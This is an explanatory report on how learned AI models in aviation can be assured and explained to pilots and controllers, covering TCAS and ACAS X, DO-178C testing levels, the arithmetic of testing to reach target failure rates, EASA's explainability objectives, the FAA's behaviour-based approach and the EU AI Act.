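# Validating AI reasoning and explaining AI decisions to pilots and air traffic controllers

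## Why AI decisions in aviation are hard to check and to explain

Aviation is beginning to use artificial intelligence (AI) for safety-related work, such as predicting where air traffic will become congested or helping a crew compare airports when they have to divert. Many of these AI systems contain a *learned model*, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from simulated practice. Because no programmer wrote the model's rules one by one, nobody can find the reasons for a particular decision by reading its code. This is a problem for aviation because its methods of approving software depend on being able to do so.

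Those methods are called *assurance*, the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. Assurance includes verification, which checks a system against its requirements, and validation, which checks that the requirements and the system suit the real task. An *explanation*, by contrast, is information for a person about how or why a system produced a particular result. Specialists disagree about how much explanations can contribute to assurance and whether they help a system's *operators*, the people who work with it live, make better decisions.

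### Who decides what on one flight

A flight is due to leave Denver for New York on an afternoon with thunderstorms over Ohio. Hours before departure, traffic flow managers compare the number of flights bound for each airport and block of airspace with the number that controllers there can handle. Storms reduce that number, so the managers hold some flights on the ground and send others around the weather. The crew receives these decisions as a later departure time and a longer route.

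From the gate onwards, ground and tower controllers direct the flight first, then departure controllers, then a series of en route controllers who each look after one sector of airspace. Their first duty is to maintain *separation*, the minimum distance required between aircraft. For en route traffic on radar, this is commonly five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. When a controller sees that two aircraft's tracks will converge in some minutes, they tell one crew to turn, climb or change speed. The pilots carry out the instruction but can decline it if they judge it unsafe, because the captain has the final say over the aircraft.

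The last layer is a *collision-avoidance system*, onboard equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. Most airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). About once a second, it sends a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay of the reply, then divides it by the closing speed to get the time left until the closest approach. For example, two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds. When 20 to 48 seconds remain, depending on altitude, TCAS announces the traffic so that the crew can look for it. When 15 to 35 seconds remain, and the altitudes are also too close, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend at a certain rate. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages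 so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. International rules require pilots to follow the advisory even if it contradicts an instruction a controller has just given, and the controller usually learns of the advisory only when a pilot reports it by radio.

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For its successor family, ACAS X, they used a computer to calculate the best advisory for each situation from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold, and stored the results in large tables. Researchers have since trained neural networks to replace such tables.

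Learned models have also entered, or may soon enter, most of the other stages of the flight. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists assistance to aircrew and controllers among the uses that industry is exploring, along with drone operations, predictive maintenance and safety data analysis. The worked examples in EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning include a landing aid that uses camera images, an automatic taxiing system from Boeing and a model that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that American flow managers already have SMART, an AI-supported tool that covers all 22 en route centres. In the cockpit, AI is at the demonstration stage. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes an aid from the company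 Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and see what is uncertain. Its maker stresses that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

Most of these systems only give advice, at least for now. But keeping a human in charge does not by itself ensure safety, because an operator who accepts the advice 99 times in 100 has in practice handed over most of the decision. The goal is *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little.

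The layers also affect one another. Suppose a learned flow tool moves forty flights south of the storms, into a sector where a second learned tool advises the controller on conflicts. Developers trained the second tool on ordinary days, with few examples of afternoons like this one. Its advice gets worse just as the controller has least time to question it, some crews receive late instructions, and collision-avoidance units begin to issue advisories that the controller does not know about. Each component may still meet its own requirements throughout. Engineers call this *system-level behaviour* because it arises from the interaction of people and machines rather than from any single part. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which describes assurance work for an autonomous cargo aircraft, argues that because safety depends on the whole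 system, redundancy and conventional safety layers around a learned model can limit the harm the model does. The quality of one model therefore does not determine whether the system is safe.

### How engineers check ordinary software

In conventional assurance, engineers first write requirements for what the software must do, and a safety analysis identifies what could fail and how bad the result would be. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA overview by Goodloe, describes the next steps. Engineers refine the requirements into a specification of the output required for each input, then into a design, and then into code. At each step, they demonstrate that the result traces back to the original requirements and safety analyses. They also keep the code simple so that its behaviour is easier to predict. For example, safety-critical programs tend to avoid recursion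 and do not allocate new memory while they run.

An engineer can trace any requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it and the tests that check it, and can trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. A line that traces to no requirement is suspect because it may do something nobody asked for.

Engineers check this with structural coverage. They derive tests from the requirements, run them, and look at which parts of the code the tests never reached. An unreached part points to a gap in the tests or requirements, or to code that should not be there. The strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires that every decision in the code take each possible outcome, that every condition in a decision be both true and false at some point, and that the tests show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

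For example, a program sounds a warning if the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or the flaps are in the landing position. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition affects the result. In the first test, the gear is up, the aircraft is below 500 feet and the flaps are in another position, so the warning sounds. The second test changes only the gear, and the warning does not sound. The third returns the gear to up but places the aircraft above 500 feet, which also prevents the warning. The fourth differs from the third only in that the flaps are set for landing, and the warning sounds again. A reviewer can point to the path each test follows through the code.

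The more harm a program's failure could do, the more of this work it needs. DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, has five levels based on that harm.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate for the failure, per flight hour | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | One in a billion | Tests show that each condition affects its decision (MC/DC) |
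| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | One in ten million | Every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | One in 100,000 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | One in a thousand | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

The rates come from the rules for certifying large aircraft, and they apply to a whole function, including its hardware. DO-178C requires more thorough work at higher levels, on the reasoning that careful requirements, traced code and rigorous tests leave fewer faults. It does not require anyone to measure how often software fails. Ground-based air traffic control systems have comparable scales. EASA's 2024 guidance initially excluded learned models from the two highest airborne levels.

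### What goes missing when training sets the behaviour

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, developers supply examples with the right answers, such as camera images with the runway marked, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to shrink the difference between the network's output and those answers.

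*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The program acts in a simulated environment and receives numerical rewards or penalties, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the total. A program learning to direct traffic might lose 1,000 points whenever two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum and one point for every instruction it issues. The scoring does not specify which aircraft should turn, or when. After training, the weights determine what the program does in every situation it can meet, but no document sets out those choices. European guidance did not cover this kind of training until EASA (2026) added it in a draft released for comment in June.

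Engineers cannot trace the code or weights of a neural network to individual requirements. The code is short and general, and the same few hundred lines can find a runway or recommend a turn, depending on the file of weights. A line that multiplies two numbers and adds a third therefore plays a part in every requirement. Each output depends on thousands or millions of weights together, so an engineer cannot name the requirement that any single weight serves. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that regulators expect developers to connect every function to a documented requirement, while a trained model's recommendations come from statistical relationships learned from data.

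Code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, is also a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested. One test image runs practically all the code, so full coverage is easy to reach and almost meaningless. Some researchers have tried counting the network's units instead of lines of code, requiring the tests to activate every unit at least once. Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and "not very meaningful either". The American standards institute NIST states that the measures on which avionics software relies "do not apply to neural networks".

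In the landing-gear program, all altitudes below 500 feet lead down the same path, so one test at 300 feet can stand for many others. With a neural network, a tester learns less about similar inputs from a single test, because two inputs that look the same to a person can produce different outputs. In NIST's example, an image classifier mistakes a slightly altered stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

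For some tasks, there is also no specification to trace a model's behaviour back to. Goodloe's test is whether engineers can write an *actionable specification*, one precise enough to check behaviour against. They can for collision avoidance, because they know how to build such a system conventionally and can state what it must prevent. Most perception tasks cannot be specified this way. In Goodloe's example, many gigabytes of bird photographs do not specify what a hummingbird is. A developer would find it just as hard to define, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like in drizzle at dusk. How much assurance a learned model loses therefore varies a good deal with the task.

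### How much testing would be enough

If reading the code no longer helps, the obvious alternative is to test the finished system until the results speak for themselves. The arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per flight hour. The probability of seeing no failure at all in *T* hours is then *e*^(−*λT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, a tester has to make that probability no more than 5% for a system that fails exactly once in a billion hours:

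*e*^(−*T*/1,000,000,000) ≤ 0.05, so *T* ≥ 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3,000,000,000 hours.

One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to complete the required 3 billion hours, and a fleet of 10,000 would need about 34 years. If one failure occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining changes the weights and so produces a new system, and the hours flown by the old one can't simply be carried over.

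Ordinary programs have this problem too. Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that classical statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing, and that models which extrapolate from a program's improving record do not remove the need for it.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how regulators can justify approving a new airliner after so few test flights. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type makes 100 million to a billion flights over its life. At first, regulators need confidence only in perhaps the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Assurance work provides a probability that the software contains no faults, and the test flights add a little evidence. Together they can support confidence in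 that short period. Six months without failure then support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet, and so on. The argument is persuasive for conventional software, but it depends on the initial probability from assurance. For a learned model, much of the usual justification for that probability is missing, which also weakens the later steps.

Simulation can supply enough test hours, but it measures safety only in the simulator. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, get through three billion hours in about four months. If the simulated pilots never misread an instruction, those hours contain no information about what happens when real pilots do, and a mishap that the simulator leaves out could by itself occur far more often than once in a billion hours.

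Engineers can try to cover the conditions in which a learned model is supposed to work, rather than accumulate hours. To do this, they must state the range of those conditions, called the *operational design domain*. EASA distinguishes this domain from the operating conditions of the whole system because the model needs finer detail. The acceptable range of one quantity may also depend on the value of another. Developers use the domain to select training data and later to check that live data stay within it.

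AI decisions in aviation are hard to check, and much harder when aircraft interact, because each added variable multiplies the number of conditions to test. Suppose seven variables describe one aircraft and its crew: two for horizontal position, and one each for altitude, heading, speed, vertical speed, and the number of seconds the pilots take to respond. If each variable is divided into ten intervals, there are ten million combinations, which a computer simulating a thousand cases a second can finish in under three hours. Two aircraft have fourteen variables, but three drop out because only relative horizontal position and relative heading matter. The remaining eleven give 100 billion combinations, or about three years of computing. A third aircraft adds seven more variables, and the same computer would then need more than 30 million years. Faster computers help with two aircraft but do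 little for a busy sector.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center made such a count for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that gives vertical advisories. Its domain has five variables: the altitude difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. Divided finely enough to be useful, these give 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and setting aside the previous advisory, which does not describe the geometry of the encounter. They then removed cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart or were too far apart in height to meet in the time remaining, which left 76,416 combinations.

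They compared this list with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which covered only 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.6%. Those simulations had other purposes, but the result shows that a large set of test data can miss most of a small domain. Even if every combination is tested, Stefani and colleagues point out, the model may still behave wrongly in some of them. A complete list is also limited by the first reduction, which shortened it far more than the second. That reduction assumes that an aircraft holds its level while another heads for it, but in a real encounter its crew may well be following an advisory of their own.

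### Three questions about one recommendation

Much of the dispute about explanation arises because people confuse questions that have separate answers. Suppose a machine-learning tool recommends that a controller turn one of two converging aircraft 20 degrees to the left.

Anyone can check whether a tool's recommendation for two aircraft is right by projecting their tracks forward and measuring how close the aircraft will come, without knowing how the tool works.

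An AI system may recommend a left turn because of the other aircraft's speed, or perhaps because its training data contained more left turns than right. A *faithful explanation* correctly identifies what determined the model's output, whether or not the explanation sounds plausible.

A controller with a dozen aircraft on the frequency may have only a few seconds to take in an explanation of the tool's decision, which is not enough time for a faithful account of the weight the tool gave to each of 200 inputs.

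Whether a recommended turn is safe, whether the tool had a good reason for it, and whether the explanation is faithful are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. If the tool recommends a safe turn for a bad reason, its advice will work only as long as that reason happens to coincide with safety. A fluent explanation that has little to do with how the model works may persuade a controller to make a wrong turn. A faithful explanation of a wrong turn may expose the mistake, but only to someone who has time to study it.

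Some disagreements among specialists look smaller when checking an AI system is treated separately from explaining its decisions to users. NIST calls explainability necessary but not sufficient for assurance. Goodloe doubts that current explanations add much to assurance, even when they help developers improve the product. He also remarks that people often misplace their trust, so it matters more that a system is trustworthy than that it is trusted. His doubt about explanations is not decisive, because testing cannot settle whether a model's outputs are right across the whole domain. Knowing what drives those outputs is one of the few clues to how the model will behave where nobody has tested it. That gives even a sceptic some reason to examine how the model works, but no reason to show the same material to a pilot.

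### Who needs an explanation, and of what

Goodloe's advice is to ask, whenever somebody promises explainability, "explain what and to who". EASA names four groups with a claim to an explanation.

To find and repair faults, developers need to know which inputs drive the output, where in the domain performance drops, and whether the training data biased the model. They can spend weeks on a single odd result and read technical material that a pilot would not understand.

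To decide whether the evidence justifies approval, certifiers need to see the model's limits and how the developers established them, in a form they can check independently. An explanation of one decision is of limited use to them, because they are approving millions of decisions the model has yet to make.

Investigators and maintenance staff, whom EASA groups together, examine the system's decisions after the event. They need a record of its inputs and outputs, with enough of its internal state to reconstruct why it produced those outputs. Goodloe compares this to the flight recorder. He considers it sound engineering that can improve the next version, but thinks it adds nothing to the case for approving the current one.

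According to EASA, developers, certifiers and investigators all want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings, whereas operators want information appropriate to the operation. They want enough to anticipate what the system will do, understand what it has just done, and judge whether to rely on it. EASA's definition of explainability therefore includes timing as well as content. A controller has only seconds, while a flow manager weighing a reroute two hours ahead can read a paragraph and ask for more.

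A pilot who receives a resolution advisory from TCAS, the collision avoidance system, should begin to respond within about five seconds. TCAS announces "climb, climb" without an explanation, and the crew climbs. Decades of this accepted practice show that operators can act safely on instructions that nobody explains to them at the time. They can do so because engineers could read and test the rules beforehand, and because pilots train for the manoeuvre. The field is divided over whether operators could act as safely on unexplained instructions from a learned model, whose rules nobody can read beforehand.

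### Five views on what to do

Some, notably EASA, would have regulators approve AI systems only if they provide explanations suited to each audience. Others would not insist on explanations, but would prove that a model's behaviour stays within safe limits or pair it with a *runtime monitor*, a simpler, trusted component that checks the model's output in operation and can replace it. A third group wants systems that reason in terms controllers already use and are *interpretable by design*, meaning that people can read the decision procedure itself without a separate explaining tool. A fourth group would limit what AI may decide. It includes pilots' representatives such as the European Cockpit Association, which argues in a statement reported in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the label "AI" does not justify accepting less control or understanding. The last group argues that accidents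 often arise from interactions between components, so an explanation must cover the whole system of people and machines, including the model.

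## The case for requiring AI systems to explain themselves

EASA makes the fullest case for requiring explanations. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". The paper sets objectives for *applicants*, the companies that seek approval for a system, and 19 of these objectives (EXP-01 to EXP-19) concern explanation. The objectives are not yet binding, but EASA can refer to them in individual certification projects and is now turning them into rules.

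### Why operators, developers and investigators need reasons

In every system the paper covers, the operator remains accountable for the operation, even where software chooses and carries out an action. EASA reasons that people who answer for a decision must be able to judge it. Suppose a flight from Denver to New York has to divert, and a machine-learning aid ranks Pittsburgh above Buffalo. If the screen shows only the ranking, the captain can accept it or redo the whole comparison. If it also shows that the ranking was based on fuel, weather and runway length, the captain can see that it left out a passenger with chest pains and each airport's distance from a hospital. The explanation lets the captain combine what the crew knows with what the aid calculated. More testing beforehand could not do this, because no tester knew about the passenger.

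The argument for requiring explanations is weaker when operators can check the advice directly, as controllers can when a system suggests a turn for two converging aircraft. A ranking of airports or a plan to reroute forty flights depends on events that may be hours away, so nobody can check it as quickly. EASA's EXP-10 allows for this difference by having applicants work out, for each output, how much explanation the operator's task needs.

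Developers use explanations to find faults. For example, a model that finds runways in camera images might score 99% in tests but rely on the shoreline, because most of its training images came from approaches over water. If the test images came from the same flights, the tests would not reveal the fault. A map of the pixels that most influenced the output would highlight the shoreline, and the developers would know which images to collect next. The map may be imperfect, but developers can check it by testing whether the model fails on inland runways. A pilot on final approach cannot run that test, so an imperfect explanation is more useful to developers than to operators.

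Investigators need to reconstruct what happened in an accident. If they have the model's inputs and the exact version that was running, they can replay the last minutes before the accident, then change one input at a time to see what would have altered the advice. This works only if the model has not changed since. EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules do not let models keep learning in operation and require updates to be made through documented changes. That restriction is mainly for safety, but it also preserves evidence for investigators.

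### EASA's definition, clause by clause

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give a person "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", with appropriate detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results.

Under EXP-11, information is understandable if operators perceive it correctly, can make sense of it in the context of their task, and can act on it. An accurate table of the model's weights would fail this test.

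Under EASA's EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the person who receives it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, the weight it gave to each factor, the features of the situation it considered, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of its data. The sources matter because two pilots who get their weather from different sources may disagree without knowing why. In a relevant explanation of the diversion, the system might tell the captain that Pittsburgh is twelve minutes closer, that the crosswind there is lighter, and that the forecast is an hour old.

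The right level of detail depends on the operator and the situation. EASA expects novices to want more detail than experts, and everybody to want less when time is short. A long explanation takes attention away from flying or controlling traffic, while a terse one may leave the operator confused. Applicants can therefore let operators adjust the detail, or have the system adjust it within limits set by the designers. EASA also suggests that operators who trust a system may accept less detail. This criterion is questionable because operators who trust the system too much would then see the least of the information that might correct them.

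An explanation can come before or after a decision, as well as at the moment it is made. If an AI system is about to lower the landing gear, it should tell the crew first, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, EASA sees no benefit in explaining in real time, and the explanation can follow afterwards or on request. Part of the explanation can also come long before, in training. Operators learn how a system works and later supply the reasons for its behaviour themselves, which EASA calls *latent explainability*. Pilots who obey TCAS fit this description, so their example does not refute EASA's view. However, instructors cannot teach how a learned model works if they do not understand it themselves.

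"Reliable" is the least developed part of the definition. In its list of the attributes it expects to use to assess explanations, EASA replaces the word with "validity" and defines neither term. A faithful explanation would presumably be both reliable and valid, but EASA does not explicitly require explanations to be faithful.

### What applicants would have to show

EASA distinguishes *development explainability*, for engineers, certifiers and investigators, from *operational explainability*, for operators. Engineers may need to understand the whole model, while a controller usually wants to understand one output.

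Under EASA's development objectives, applicants first list everyone other than operators who needs an explanation, along with their roles and expertise (EXP-01), and establish what each group needs (EXP-02). At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. Applicants then choose and document their explanation methods (EXP-03). EASA's examples come from image recognition and include saliency maps, which mark the most influential parts of an image, and local approximations, which use a simpler model to imitate the original around a single case. EASA presents these as illustrations and expects research to produce better methods.

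The next five objectives concern the model's limits. The system should indicate its confidence in its output (EXP-04). It should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain (EXP-05), whether its outputs stay within the expected performance (EXP-06), and whether its confidence is high enough (EXP-07). Applicants must ensure that the system records the results (EXP-08).

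EXP-09 deals with the record itself. An airline or air traffic service can use it to monitor whether its staff use the system safely, and the developer can use it to watch for drift, a gradual change in the inputs away from the conditions the model was trained on. For accident investigators, the record should cover inputs, outputs and any breakdown in communication between the operator and the system. That may mean recording voices, or images of the operator's workstation. On an aircraft, the memory that holds the record must survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power.

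On the operational side, EXP-10 to EXP-17 cover the need for explanations and their clarity, relevance, detail, timing and validity. The last two objectives again concern the model's limits. Operators need procedures for responding when a monitor reports a problem (EXP-18), and they need to hear about unsafe conditions early enough to act (EXP-19).

Eight of the 19 objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-09 and the last two, can therefore be met without working out why the model gave a particular output. They require confidence estimates, monitors, records and procedures. A controller who learns that a tool is working outside its domain can disregard its advice without knowing why it recommended a left turn. These objectives would be worth keeping even if every method of computing a model's reasons proved unreliable.

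EASA requires *learning assurance*, evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model performs well on new data. It also does not offer explanation as a substitute for this evidence, and writes that explainability is "impractical" without the confidence the evidence provides.

### How the duty changes with the AI's authority

EASA classifies AI systems by how they divide work and authority with people. The 2024 paper covers Levels 1 to 3, and EASA has since described a Level 0 for background analysis. The table lists the levels alongside the explanations EASA expects operators to need.

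| Level | Who does what | Example | Explanation for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with operators and no link to decisions | Background processing of sensor data | No operator deals with it directly |
| 1A | AI improves the information; a person decides | A display that points out nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules for displays |
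| 1B | AI supports the choice; a person decides | A ranking of diversion airports | Enough to decide whether to use the advice |
| 2A | AI carries out actions, and may select them; a person directs it and can override everything | Automatic set-up for landing | Feedback on what it decided and did, with reasons that help the person reach their goal |
| 2B | AI and a person share decisions and reassign tasks as they go | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a common plan |
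| 3A | AI decides and acts; a person steps in after an alert | One person overseeing several drones | Enough to override it when safety requires |
| 3B | AI decides and acts alone | A fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no operator |

Development explainability applies from Level 1 to Level 3, so the makers of a fully autonomous aircraft would still have to provide explanations to certifiers and investigators. A system's level is fixed and reflects the most authority it can exercise. Applicants in doubt should assume the higher level. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035. If so, the duties at Level 1 will matter most for some years.

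The weak point in EASA's scheme is Level 1A, which includes conflict probes (tools that warn controllers of future conflicts) that use AI to analyse how aircraft climb. EASA expects this use of AI to leave the controller's work unchanged and requires no special explanation. But if the model predicts that an aircraft will climb faster than it does, the controller may see no conflict and never realise that there was a decision to make. When a Level 1B tool recommends a bad turn, the controller has a recommendation to question. EASA's levels measure an AI system's authority, which is not the same as its influence on what people do.

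### From guidance to rules

EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* make the 2024 concept paper the basis for new rules. They list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, covering areas from aircraft design to controller licensing.

EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering Levels 1 and 2, which could later extend to all parts of aviation. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone regulation site, a specification on human-centred design includes operational explainability, shared situational awareness and error management. EASA told Halldale that explainability helps operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. This aim is narrower than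 the 2024 definition, which concerns how a system produces its results. Confidence estimates and monitors could achieve much of the narrower aim.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. Ryan also reported that a second proposal would apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation, which 120magl had expected in 2026. Until EASA's proposals become law, European aviation has guidance on explainable AI but no binding rules specific to it.

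EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June 2026, took comments until 12 August, and still listed it as a proposal in early December. The proposal adds guidance on Level 3 and on symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, two techniques that pose very different problems for explanation. A symbolic AI system draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules, so it can in principle list the ones it used. A model trained by reinforcement learning chooses an action for the rewards it may bring later. A full answer to "why turn left now?" therefore has to include what the model learned in training about the next several minutes, which saliency maps were not designed to show.

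At Level 3, the proposal also changes who needs the explanation. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that EASA envisages remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only after an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent technical system monitors in place of a human. A person who is suddenly alerted needs an explanation that is quick to grasp and covers what happened before the alert. A technical system needs data it can process, and human readability matters only to the engineers.

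### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, affects aviation indirectly. As passed that year, Article 2 exempts high-risk AI in certain products from most of the Act because other EU laws already regulate those products. One of these laws is the Basic Regulation on civil aviation, under which EASA works. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components for airworthiness, air traffic management or drones. An aircraft manufacturer's duty to explain will therefore come from aviation rules, and the phrase "take into account" gives the drafters of those rules some freedom.

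The requirements include automatic logs (Article 12), enough transparency for the organisations that use a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately (Article 13), and effective human oversight (Article 14). Article 13 requires the instructions to describe a system's ability to explain its outputs "where applicable", but it does not oblige every system to have that ability. EASA goes further than the Act by calling explainability a property that any safety-related system should have.

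The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. The resulting regulation, which also amends the Basic Regulation, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, which include managing road traffic but not air traffic. The 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products. Neither date by itself creates a duty to explain AI decisions in the cockpit or control room, because that depends on when the aviation rules arrive.

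### Could a false explanation comply?

Critics of mandatory explanation point out that a company can supply an explanation that is neither true to the system's reasoning nor useful. Suppose that a neural network ranks the diversion airports and a separate program generates the reasons, stating that Pittsburgh is closer and has better weather. This explanation is clear, brief, timely and accurate about Pittsburgh, but the network ranked Pittsburgh first because most flights in its training data had diverted there. The captain now relies more on the ranking but has learned nothing about how the network will behave when Pittsburgh is a bad choice. In that case, requiring an explanation has made the flight less safe than showing the ranking alone would have.

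EASA's objective EXP-17 requires applicants to ensure that each explanation is valid. But the objective is a single sentence, and EASA does not describe any *anticipated means of compliance* (the kind of work or evidence it expects to accept) for it. EASA describes them for each of the six preceding objectives, EXP-11 to EXP-16.

A British project shows how developers might fill the gap. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026) describes a simulation of Britain's en route airspace in which AI agents control traffic. The project displays the agents' plans in a format familiar to controllers, so that experts can assess the agents' planning, a skill trainee controllers must also demonstrate. The developers expect these assessments to provide evidence that the explanations are valid. A plan is a good choice of explanation because anyone with the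 logs can compare it with what the agent then did. Experts can also judge whether the plan is sensible, but they cannot tell from it why the agent preferred it to another, so a bad reason could go unnoticed.

EASA also replies that its approach to safety relies on more than explanations. Learning assurance comes first, and separate measures address the risk that remains when nobody can fully open the "AI black box". Explanation is only one of several influences on trust, and a warning that the system is malfunctioning should reduce that trust. EASA also admits that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives. These points make its position more cautious than the phrase "any safety-related AI-based system" suggests. They do not fully answer the critics, because a captain could still believe a misleading explanation even if assurance elsewhere is good.

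EASA could give a better answer, because it has already defined a relevant explanation as one that helps people to assess a decision. An applicant could give controllers a mixture of good and bad advice in a simulator, with and without explanations, and count how often they accept the good advice and reject the bad. An explanation can be useful without reflecting how the model reached its output, so the applicant would also have to change the factors that an explanation names and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. For EXP-12, EASA suggests what an explanation might contain but does not call for such a trial. If EASA required both tests, the program that wrote the sentence about Pittsburgh would probably fail the second test.

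## The case for proving safe behaviour without explaining it

A regulator could avoid false explanations by not asking for explanations. Some specialists would approve an AI system based on a mathematical proof or a runtime monitor, even if no one can explain why the system behaves as it does.

The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is closer to this position than EASA is. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) mentions explainability only as a research topic. Conventional assurance relies on designers being able to explain every aspect of a model. The FAA accepts that they cannot do this for learned models, and is looking for new methods of assurance. One proposal is an industry standard for "black-box" validation, which judges an algorithm by its inputs and outputs alone. The FAA would apply the standard only to models for which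 such validation is adequate, and has set no date for it.

The FAA also objects to treating AI as a colleague. EASA expects a Level 2B system to discuss and negotiate a plan with the pilot, whereas the FAA considers it unsafe for pilots to imagine that they can reason or negotiate with a machine. The FAA wants pilots to understand a system's modes, normal operation and malfunctions well, which is close to what EASA expects them to learn in training. The two regulators therefore disagree more about whether the system itself must give reasons than about what pilots should know.

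### How good the behaviour must be

To approve a model by its behaviour, a regulator needs a target. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives one for a camera-based aid that warns a taxiing crew of "No Entry" signs. The safety assessment allows one lost warning per 1,000 flight hours. Part of that allowance goes to the sign detector, and Pai halves that part because a flight encounters two such signs on average. The detector may then miss about two signs in 10,000.

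The detector examines twelve images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in enough of them. Suppose six are enough, and the network misses the sign in 12% of images, independently of one another. The probability of seven or more misses is then about 1.6 in 10,000, which meets the target. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the network recognises a sign. But low sun that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next eleven, and then the misses are not independent. An engineer who knew which features the network relies on would be more likely to predict when that will happen.

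### ACAS X as a precedent

Supporters of approval by behaviour can point to ACAS X, because a computer, not a person, worked out its advice. The method, *dynamic programming*, works backwards from the end of an encounter. For every situation *s* and advisory *a*, the computer calculates a value *Q*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

*R* is the immediate reward, which is strongly negative for a near collision and slightly negative for an advisory, to discourage needless alerts. *P* is the probability that the next situation will be *s′*, and the sum runs over every possible *s′*. The last term is the value of the best advisory *a′* in that next situation. The computer starts the table at the closest approach, where the aircraft have either missed each other or not, and works back in time one step at a time. In flight, the system issues the advisory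 with the highest value.

In a simplified case with one decision left, suppose that a near collision scores −10,000 points and an advisory scores −100. If the risk of a near collision is 3% without an advisory and 0.5% with a climb advisory, the expected score is −300 without the advisory and −150 with it, so the system tells the crew to climb. If the risks are 1% and 0.2%, the expected scores are −100 and −120, so the system issues no advisory.

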